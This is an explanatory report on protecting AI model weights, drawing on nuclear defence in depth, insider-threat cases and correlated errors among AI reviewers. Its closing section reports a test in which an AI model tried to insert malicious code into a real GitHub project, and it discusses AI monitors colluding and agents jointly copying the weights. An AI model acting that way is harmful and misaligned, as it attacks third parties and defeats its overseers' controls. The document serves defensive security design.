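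The draft repeats NIST's advice to consider rotating approvers, which makes collusion harder. If two of ten approvers are conspiring and a computer picks a random pair each day, the chance that it picks both of them on a given day is 1 in 45. But if they can wait a year, they will almost certainly be paired at least once. Rotation therefore helps most when the conspirators cannot choose when requests come, or when honest colleagues are likely to notice the plot first.

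NIST also warns that dual authorisation can be dangerous when safety requires an immediate response. The laboratory can largely avoid this problem by letting any one key holder pause the agents or cut the outgoing connection, while requiring three to approve a release of the weights. An unnecessary pause would waste some working time, which the laboratory can tolerate.

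## Making sure the barriers do not fail together

The laboratory now has several barriers around its model weights. Three key holders must approve a release, a hardware device limits outgoing data, and staff can cut the connection when an alarm sounds. Suppose the device and the alarm each have a 1% chance of failing when someone tries to steal the weights. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. But if one technician maintains both and can misconfigure them on the same afternoon, the chance may be far higher.

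### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often correct for this with the beta-factor model. Each barrier fails with probability p, and a fraction β of its failures come from causes that disable the other barrier too. Both barriers then fail with a probability of about

((1 − β)p)² + βp.

The first term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers shared causes. If p is 1% and β is 10%, the probability that both barriers fail is about 0.11%, eleven times what it would be if they failed independently. Shared causes account for more than 90% of that probability.

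A third barrier with the same shared weakness would reduce the chance only to 0.10%, but halving β would reduce it to about 0.06%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, recommends building two protection channels that measure different physical quantities or use different technologies, signal paths or power sources.

The error from assuming independence grows with the number of barriers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Even if only 1% of each technique's failures came from a cause shared by all ten (β = 1%), the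 chance of all ten failing together would be about 0.1%, ten million times higher than if the failures were independent.

Designers rarely know β, because shared failures are too uncommon to provide much data. β also describes accidents better than attacks, since a thief can target the technician who maintains both barriers.

### Five levels in a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers have tried for decades to keep barriers independent. In its 1996 report, INSAG-10, the IAEA's advisory group sets out five levels of defence, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails:

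| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control systems, automatic limits and monitoring |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Built-in safety systems and accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Extra equipment and accident management |
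| 5 | Reduce harm from a large release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant |

The single-failure criterion, a rule of reactor design, requires a safety system to work even if any one of its components fails. If a reactor needs one pump to cool it in an emergency, it must have at least two. But two identical pumps in the same room would satisfy this rule, even though a flood would stop both.

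INSAG-10 therefore also recommends putting duplicate equipment in separate places to protect against fires and floods. It recommends diversity, or using equipment that does the same job in a different way, to protect against mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance. Independent levels cannot protect against some failures. For example, no later level could be relied on if the steel vessel around a reactor core suddenly burst, so engineers choose its materials carefully, build in extra strength and inspect it regularly.

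Independence also makes reliability easier to check. If a safety system must fail no more than once in 10,000 emergencies, two independent barriers can each fail as often as once in 100, a rate that operators have some hope of confirming from experience. A single barrier would have to meet the 1 in 10,000 limit alone, and operators might never see enough failures to know whether it did.

### The flood at Fukushima

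On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the power grid. The emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. The water disabled nearly all the generators, many of the batteries, the switchgear that distributed power and the pumps that brought in seawater for cooling. Fuel melted in three reactors.

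The plant had spare generators, but most were in basements. Two in another building, cooled by air instead of seawater, survived but were useless because the water had reached their switchgear. A third air-cooled generator still had a working connection, and operators used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 cool.

The flood affected several levels of defence at once. It disabled safety systems at level 3 and left operators at level 4 without most of their instruments and lighting. Damaged roads and communications then hampered the emergency response at level 5. INSAG-10 had warned 15 years earlier that a fire, flood or earthquake could cause an accident and also disable the means of dealing with it. The plant's owner had prepared for a tsunami less than half as high as the one that struck.

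According to OECD-NEA's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants*, the accident raised questions about how effective defence in depth was and how to improve it. Nuclear engineers have kept the five levels. IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) gives a method for checking each level against the ways its safety functions could fail.

### Programs written separately with the same mistakes

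Barriers can also fail together when people who never meet make the same mistake. Software engineers once hoped to make critical programs reliable by asking several teams to write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a majority vote on the output. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the teams make different mistakes.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every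 program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had checked thoroughly.

Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. That is about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to a calculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

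Roughly half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and shared failures occurred across both universities. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, more than one student forgot that two of the points can lie in opposite directions from the third, as well as in the same direction. The most experienced student's program also shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one fairly small program. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but did not say that it never works.

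*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Twenty-three models each wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. On the million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, though a smaller one is sometimes enough. Programs in different languages and from different companies' agents shared this fault.

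Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 of the million tests on average, while a group of three deciding by majority failed 131. The worst program failed 10,469 tests, and the worst group failed 419. Voting corrected errors that only one member of a group made, and the remaining failures were mostly errors that at least two members shared.

### When more guards give less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure in three ways. First, the guards could share a hidden cause of failure, since any new guard might be working for terrorists and could help them defeat the whole force. Second, guards may shirk because they expect their colleagues to respond. Third, managers may overcompensate by taking greater risks because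 the site seems well protected.

Aircraft engines illustrate the first danger. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the other stops, but every extra engine also adds to the chance of a fire that destroys the aircraft.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another and added that a site expanding its force in a hurry may overwork its guards or vet new ones less carefully. But he argued that these problems show only that managers should choose the number of guards carefully. A larger force may have enough people to apply a two-person rule to critical tasks. One traitor among 20 guards also matters less in a fight than one among five, and guards who think they can win are less likely to run away.

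Bunn showed that the benefit of adding guards depends heavily on how much each one is assumed to reduce everyone's effectiveness. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. The force is most effective with two guards and has no effect with six. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force then improves until it has five guards, when it is about 92% effective, and declines slowly after that. If the reduction is only 5%, five guards are about 99% effective, and adding more does no harm over the range he considered.

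No public data showed which of these curves was right. Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks nuclear sites already held, though guards who know they are being tested are probably less likely to shirk.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's argument and supported two of the three effects. In the model, officials keep hiring guards until the public feels secure, but their capacity to supervise guards stays the same. Infiltrators therefore become more common, and security starts to fall before it reaches the intended level. Shirking wastes guards and makes infiltration more damaging. Overcompensation does not reduce security by itself, but leaves the site more vulnerable to infiltrators.

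The simulation shows that Sagan's first two effects could happen, but it can't show how large they are, because Ghaffarzadegan had to assume their strength. The result also depends on supervision failing to keep up with hiring, so a manager who adds supervisors along with guards might avoid much of the problem.

Adding equipment does not necessarily make a site's defences independent either. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that fences and alarms only detect or delay intruders, so they all depend on somebody responding. If the response force does not come, a second fence delays the theft but does not prevent it.

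### AI reviewers that make the same mistakes

An AI model is cheap to copy, but if the laboratory had ten copies review each agent's requests, they would tend to miss the same things. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar problem when a single model writes, defends and tests software. The model tends to overlook the same weaknesses when testing the software as when writing it, so the later stages are unlikely to catch them.

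Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

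A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth. If n reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models would never raise the number to 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, though independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

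Many of Kohli's questions were ambiguous, and the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements with that majority. But the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on another task, choosing the better of two answers, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Suppose two reviewers like these each approve 8% of bad requests. If they were independent, both would approve only 0.64%. At 7.7 times that rate,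 both would approve 4.9%, so the second would stop fewer than half of the bad requests the first let through.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this overlap, because accurate models would all be marked wrong on the same questions. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key barely changed the correlation for a panel of smaller models, but such mistakes could matter more for models that are rarely wrong.

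Models also tend to make the same errors on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the event-forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

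Mixing strong and weak models can make a panel more independent, but independent reviewers are of little use if they are too weak to recognise a bad request. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six advanced ones, its effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%.

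A designer may be able to look for independence before choosing reviewers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much the writing of 38 models differed by compressing their answers together, since texts that share many patterns compress well as a pair. The models that differed most had about half as much excess overlap in their errors as those that differed least. The relationship was fairly weak after controlling for the models' ability and the meaning of their answers, so the measure is better for making a shortlist than for proving independence.

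The reviewer should at least run on a different model from the agents it reviews. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. The laboratory gains more from a different kind of barrier, such as the hardware limit on outgoing data, which an agent cannot bypass by persuasion.

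The same concern applies to methods for training AI models to behave as their developers intend. Dung and Mai checked seven such methods against seven general ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of them. They argue that researchers should often prefer a somewhat less reliable method if it fails under different conditions from the rest.

### What makes collusion easy or hard

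Reviewers can make the same mistake without communicating, but they might also help one another to deceive the people who rely on them. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that designers can make such collusion very difficult, even among AI systems much more capable than people. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay by Drexler, reprints the conditions on which the argument rests:

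| Easier to collude | Harder to collude |
|---|---|
| Few systems need to take part | Many systems need to take part |
| The plan works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins the plan |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposing goals |
| Any two can communicate freely | They can communicate only through limited channels |
| They deal with one another repeatedly and see what the others do | Each makes a single decision and sees little of the others |
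| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Drexler suggests having several different systems propose answers and others look for faults in them, with each system seeing only the information its task requires. If any one critic can expose a deception, a dishonest system has to win over every critic. Drexler notes that competing proposals and varied critics also improve the answers, so designers have a reason besides safety to work this way.

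A thousand copies of one model would satisfy the first condition for making collusion hard but not the third. They could coordinate without exchanging messages, because each could guess what the others would do by considering what it would do itself. The measurements of shared errors suggest that models from different companies are also less different than Drexler's argument requires, although models can make the same mistakes without having the same goals.

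Working agents often fail to meet the other conditions too. They may keep notes from earlier tasks, write to shared files and see the results of one another's work. Some people who find Drexler's argument convincing for large, carefully designed groups doubt that it holds when only two very capable systems check each other. The laboratory could move closer to Drexler's conditions by having each reviewer start every request without any memory of earlier ones, and by preventing reviewers from writing anything that another reviewer will read.

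### Listing what the barriers share

To check whether barriers are independent, a designer can list everything each one depends on and look for items that appear more than once. Separate trust domains are a good start, but a flood or a software fault can disable barriers that no single person controls. Suppose the laboratory adds an AI monitor that watches outgoing transfers. Its list might include the following:

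| What they share | What the designer finds | Barriers that could fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | One company made the data limiter and the devices that store the keys | Data limit and key holders' approval |
| Administrator | One technician can change the settings of the limiter and the alarm | Data limit and alarm |
| Power | The monitor and the alarm are on the same circuit | Monitor and alarm |
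| Software | The alarm and the key holders' computers install the same updates | Alarm and key holders' approval |
| Training data | The monitor and the agents run on the same model | Monitor and any check the agents make on one another |
| Incentives | Key holders and alarm staff get a bonus if a product ships on time | Key holders' approval and response to alarms |

For each shared item, the designer then asks what would still prevent the loss if that item failed or an attacker took control of it. The most urgent items are those for which no barrier would remain to stop a thief from taking the weights.

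Some shared causes of failure do no harm if the barriers fail safely. If the outgoing connection closes whenever the monitor or alarm loses power, a power cut stops work but does not help a thief. Fukushima's engineers did not have this option, because a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down.

Using two suppliers helps only if an attacker has to defeat both of their products. Suppose each supplier's data limiter has a 2% chance of containing a hidden way to switch it off, and the two are independent. If all outgoing data must pass through both limiters, the chance that a thief can get past both is 0.04%. If each limiter instead guards a separate connection, the thief needs only one of them to be faulty, and the chance is about 4%. The designer also has to check where the suppliers get their parts, because two brands of limiter may contain the same chip.

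The laboratory could measure the overlap between reviewers directly by mixing 1,000 bad requests into the normal ones and recording which ones each reviewer approves. Suppose two reviewers each approve 50. If their mistakes are independent, about two or three requests should get past both. If 25 get past both, β is about one half. A small overlap is less conclusive, since the reviewers may still share a weakness that none of the test requests exposed.

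Incentives are easy to overlook because they do not appear on equipment diagrams. If the key holders and the alarm staff all lose money when a product is late, a tight deadline could make both groups careless at the same time. The laboratory could pay the alarm staff the same whether or not the product ships on time, and have them report to someone who is not responsible for releasing it.

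## Managing people with authorised access

The laboratory has to let some people through its barriers, however independent those barriers are. Key holders, the backup administrator and the technician who maintains the alarm all need access to do their jobs. They are insiders, meaning people with authorised access, whether or not they intend harm.

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders stole the material or helped the thieves in every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other cases, nobody noticed the material being removed, and Bunn and Sagan think insiders were probably responsible for those too. The finding covers only thefts that were discovered, and undetected thefts may involve insiders even more often, because a break-in is harder to hide than a quiet removal by an employee.

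Bunn and Sagan draw ten lessons from failures at nuclear sites and in armies, banks and other organisations. Most are warnings against managers' comfortable assumptions, such as the belief that disloyalty happens only in other organisations.

### What insiders know

In 1992, a long-serving employee named Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a plant in Podolsk, Russia. He took it in small amounts that stayed within the losses the plant expected from normal processing. An outsider would have had trouble finding out what those losses were.

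Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, could search the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. He also avoided jobs that would have required a lie detector test. Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about an organisation's defences against insiders need especially close supervision.

Sometimes everyone on site knows where security is weak. At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited, staff leaving the vault passed through two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian. Staff turned off the American detector on Thursdays because work in the next building set it off. They then relied on the less sensitive Russian one, so a thief could have planned a theft for that day.

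Bunn and Sagan also warn against relying on any single measure. Researchers tested 120 types of tamper-evident seal and found ways to defeat all of them, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspections revealing it.

### Recruitment and coercion

Vetting tests a person's loyalty at one moment, and that loyalty may change later. Ahmad Abouammo joined Twitter in November 2013 and met a Saudi official at its headquarters the following May, so a check at hiring could not have found their relationship. Courthouse News Service's *Man Accused of Helping Saudi Arabia Spy on Twitter Critics* describes prosecutors' claims that the official gave Abouammo a watch worth at least $20,000, and that Abouammo then looked up the contact details of two critics of the Saudi government. A jury convicted him in 2022.

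Even a loyal employee may give in to threats. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault required two managers. The thieves held both managers' families hostage. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

Insiders may also conspire. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, conspiracies made up about 10% of insider crimes. In 1998, a group at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb. Yet when Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

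Two Sikh bodyguards shot and killed the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in October 1984. One of them was a personal favourite of hers. Her security staff had prepared for an attack from outside. That June, she had sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Officials suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter of her home, but she refused because she thought it would undermine her claim to lead a secular country.

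### Warning signs that nobody acted on

Before Major Nidal Hasan shot 13 people dead at the Fort Hood army base in 2009, he had spent years defending suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors. An FBI-led task force had also intercepted his emails to a suspected terrorist.

Bunn and Sagan, drawing on work by the political scientist Amy Zegart, explain why nobody stopped Hasan. Removing an officer took a lot of work, and the army was short of psychiatrists like him. His superiors knew he would soon transfer to another base and no longer be their responsibility. Giving poor performers good reviews so that another command will take them is known as "packaged for export". Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim colleague for his opinions would look like discrimination. Every formal evaluation of him was positive, and investigators relied on those evaluations without interviewing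 anyone who worked with him. Two offices of the task force each thought the other was still watching his emails.

Each of these people had a reason to leave the problem to somebody else. The same can happen at a nuclear plant. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen arrested in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda, had worked at five American nuclear power plants. He had told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came, but apparently none of them reported it.

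In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% had earlier behaved in ways that worried supervisors or colleagues. The study looked only at saboteurs, so it does not show that such behaviour is a good predictor of sabotage. Many other employees may have behaved similarly and done no harm.

### Morale and neglected rules

In the same study, 92% of the cases followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. Bunn and Sagan recommend fair complaint procedures, praise for good work and action against bullying managers, all of which are fairly cheap. They add that nobody knows how much disgruntlement contributes to more serious acts such as stealing nuclear material.

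Staff may also stop following rules that get in the way of their work. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, an American site that stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of checking each alarm. The cameras that could have shown what was setting off the alarms had been broken for months.

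Years earlier, managers of the guard company at Y-12 had told guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The company received $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in these exercises.

One security specialist estimates that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. Bunn and Sagan support regularly looking for such rules and abolishing them so that staff take the rest seriously.

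Their last lesson is to prepare for prevention to fail. For example, the United States has encouraged countries to ship plutonium and highly enriched uranium in forms that a thief would have to process chemically before using them in a bomb. This reduces the harm from a theft even if the thief is an insider nobody suspected.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. At least 22 people caught anthrax, and five of them died. Spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and seven buildings on Capitol Hill. The letters included the words "Death to America" and "Allah is Great", which suggested a foreign terrorist.

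The FBI came to suspect American scientists instead. It first focused on Steven Hatfill, who had worked at USAMRIID, the army's main laboratory for defence against biological weapons. Hatfill was innocent, and in 2008 the government agreed to settle with him for about $5.8 million.

By then, genetic tests had led investigators to a flask of spores in the care of Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at USAMRIID who had advised the FBI early in the case. The spores in the letters included several unusual genetic variants. Of more than 1,000 samples investigators collected from laboratories, only eight contained all four variants they tested for, and all eight came from Ivins's flask or material grown from it.

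The rest of the case was circumstantial. Ivins had worked alone in the secure laboratory on an unusual number of nights shortly before the letters went out, and he told investigators that he went there to escape tension at home. The FBI also accused him of giving it a misleading sample from the flask. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no jury weighed the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone.

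Bunn and Sagan think Bruce Ivins probably sent the 2001 anthrax letters, mainly to revive interest in the threat of anthrax. He had helped develop a controversial vaccine, earned fees from patents and wanted to impress a colleague. They argue that he did not intend to kill many people, since he could have killed far more. If so, a search for people who sympathised with terrorists would have missed him.

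Several of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have made so many dry spores without anyone noticing. Investigators found no spores in his home or car, and more than 100 people had access to the flask or material from it. In 2011, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the genetic evidence supported a link to the flask but was not enough by itself to prove where the spores came from. The committee could not settle the colleagues' objection either, because it estimated that making the spores could have taken between a few days and several months.

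A panel of psychiatrists and other experts studied Ivins's sealed medical records and concluded in 2011 that the records supported the Justice Department's case. In 2000, he had told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. The panel said his history should have disqualified him from working with anthrax, and that the army could have learned of it if anyone had followed up. This was a serious failure of vetting even if somebody else sent the letters.

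A 2002 US law required laboratories with dangerous pathogens to register, and the FBI to check everyone with access against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The US Army introduced a reliability programme for biological laboratories, similar to the one for people who handle nuclear weapons. Since 2013, civilian laboratories with the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, have had to assess staff's suitability before giving them access and to keep assessing it afterwards.

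A federal advisory board recommended against a national reliability programme in 2009. It saw little evidence that such programmes identify dangerous people and feared that they would drive scientists out of the field.

Inventories have limits too. When USAMRIID checked its freezers in 2009, it found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its records. Even a perfect inventory might not reveal a theft, because a researcher can take a tiny amount of a culture and grow more. Model weights present a similar problem, because copying them leaves the original in place.

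### Vetting by level of access

Better vetting makes failures rarer but doesn't reduce the damage each one does, so it makes sense to focus most of that effort on the few people who could do the most damage.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues assigns people to five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, with stricter vetting and monitoring at each level and the custodians of the weights at the top. The laboratory's map of who could steal the weights is a better basis for assigning levels than seniority. The help-desk administrator who can reset three key holders' accounts belongs near the top until somebody removes that power, while a senior manager with no access to the weights may need much less vetting.

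*Open Questions*, a page that accompanies the draft, does not settle whether private companies can vet staff well enough to reach SL5. The alternative is for the government to get involved, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. A company cannot search intelligence files for a candidate's contacts with a foreign state, and American law bars most private employers from using lie detectors.

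In June 2026, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting staff, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. This could give companies information they now lack. But governments have failed to reliably vet even their own intelligence officers. Hanssen worked for the FBI, and Aldrich Ames passed lie detector tests while spying for Moscow inside the CIA. A laboratory should therefore not expect government help to make its vetting sufficient.

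Checks also have to continue after hiring, because debts, grievances and foreign contacts can develop later. American companies with access to classified information must already report events that could affect an employee's clearance, under guidance from the Pentagon's security agency, DCSA (2026). An AI laboratory could ask its highest-level staff to report large gifts and approaches from foreign officials. Twitter had a rule on gifts, but Abouammo allegedly ignored it, so the laboratory would also need ways to detect what staff don't report.

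### Monitoring and reporting

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a new edition of its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on 9 September 2026, the first revision since 2020. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), CISA advises organisations to bring together staff from physical security, personnel, computing, legal and privacy teams to combine what they know. Such a team might have put Hasan's emails together with his colleagues' complaints.

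CISA also warns that insiders with privileged access could corrupt an AI model's training data or alter its parameters. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out that the guide does not cover AI agents as insiders in their own right.

According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026), separate CISA guidance from January advises these teams to share personal information only with those who need it, take legal advice on privacy and employment law, and encourage staff to report concerns.

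People are more likely to report a colleague if they expect a fair and proportionate response. If every report leads to a suspension, many will say nothing about a friend who is drinking heavily or struggling with debt. The laboratory could let the team offer help first, and temporarily move the person away from the weights on full pay. Staff also need a way to report the head of security, since Hanssen himself worked in FBI counterintelligence.

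### Removing access

When an employee leaves against their will, CISA recommends that the employer coordinate with its computing and security teams, withdraw physical and remote access according to the risk, recover equipment and let the person back in only with an escort. San Francisco could not do this with Terry Childs because nobody else could administer its network.

The laboratory should cancel a departing administrator's credentials by the time the administrator learns of the dismissal, and then change any shared passwords. If a key holder leaves, the others should update their shares of the key and destroy the old ones.

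CISA cites research that put the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days. In that time, the slow thief who sends out 0.1 megabytes a second would get about 70% of the weights, unless the cap on total outgoing data stopped the transfer first.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device in a conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. OpenAI installed a camera, which the FBI says filmed one of the company's engineers checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

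The engineer, a Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, pleaded not guilty on 6 November. ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段* reported that he faced one charge of intercepting oral communications, with a maximum sentence of five years.

Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on the former OpenAI engineer's computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September. They also say he was often in contact with people connected to the Saudi government. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), he denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government.

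A judge granted him bail of $1 million on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for that government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a hearing was scheduled for 3 December.

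OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. But a limit on outgoing data would not stop someone from recording a meeting and carrying the device home. If prosecutors are right about the dates of the files, the recording went on for weeks before anyone noticed. They also say he was near the room about six times in September, though he had no authority to use it. A lock that recorded each entry might have drawn attention to this earlier.

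### What monitoring costs

Because disloyal employees are rare, most of the people a monitoring system flags will be innocent. Suppose one in 1,000 of the laboratory's staff turns against it each year, and the system flags 90% of those who do and 5% of everyone else. Among 200 staff, it would flag about ten innocent people a year and one disloyal employee every five or six years, so around 98% of the people it flagged would be innocent.

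An investigation can do lasting damage to an innocent person, as one did to Hatfill. Prosecutors accused Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, of taking weapons secrets, and many people believed he had done it for China. Nobody proved this in court, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment.

Suspicion can also fall on whole groups. Just Security reports that American officials considered barring foreign employees of AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. Gandhi's murder is the best argument for such a rule, since moving the Sikh guards outside might have saved her. But the rule would exclude many loyal people and would not stop citizens such as Hanssen and Ames. Checks on each person's access and conduct seem fairer and more useful, although they will also miss some people.

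Staff who feel watched may trust their employer less and stop reporting problems. Mika Aalto, who runs the security training company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that "fear-based monitoring" and infrequent compliance training had failed to change behaviour. In the same article, Aviv Nahum, the head of Above Security, argued that organisations need a continuous understanding of how staff behave and should not wait for the personnel or legal department to raise a concern. Both have a commercial interest in the approach they recommend, and neither offered supporting data.

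Internal dissent is harder to handle, because an employee who collects documents to warn a regulator may look much like one who collects them for a competitor. Managers could also use a system for catching thieves to identify their critics. If staff expect this, they may keep quiet about dangers that managers have missed.

The laboratory could reduce the risk by monitoring what people do with the weights and other critical systems, but not their opinions or private messages. It could tell staff what it records, require someone outside management to approve any wider search, and protect a channel to an outside regulator. If only 20 people had access that called for close monitoring, the same system would flag about one innocent person a year instead of ten.

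One objection is that a system that ignored speech would have missed the clearest warnings about Hasan, which were things he said. Colleagues can still report threats or support for violence, but the laboratory would learn less about people's intentions than by reading all their messages. A missed warning is less dangerous if no employee can release the weights alone. Hasan needed only a gun and a crowded room, so the army depended much more on noticing the danger in time.

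## Managing AI systems with authorised access

The laboratory's 1,000 AI agents have authorised access too, and some of them could do more damage than most of its staff. Before setting a limit for them, the designer has to decide whether one actor means a single running copy of a model, all copies of that model, or the company that provides it.

### One copy, one model or one provider

A limit on each running copy contains isolated mistakes. If an agent misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder, the damage is limited to what that agent could access.

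But copies of one model tend to behave alike. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic later replayed the test from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the same attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. That rate applies to one situation, not to the model's general conduct, but if all 1,000 of the laboratory's agents ran on such a model and met that situation, about 830 would misbehave at once.

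Copies of a model can also do serious damage together while each stays within its own limit. If a thousand agents can each read a different gigabyte of the weights, each is far below the laboratory's 10-gigabyte limit, but together they could copy the whole one-terabyte file. The laboratory therefore also needs a limit on what all copies of a model can do between them.

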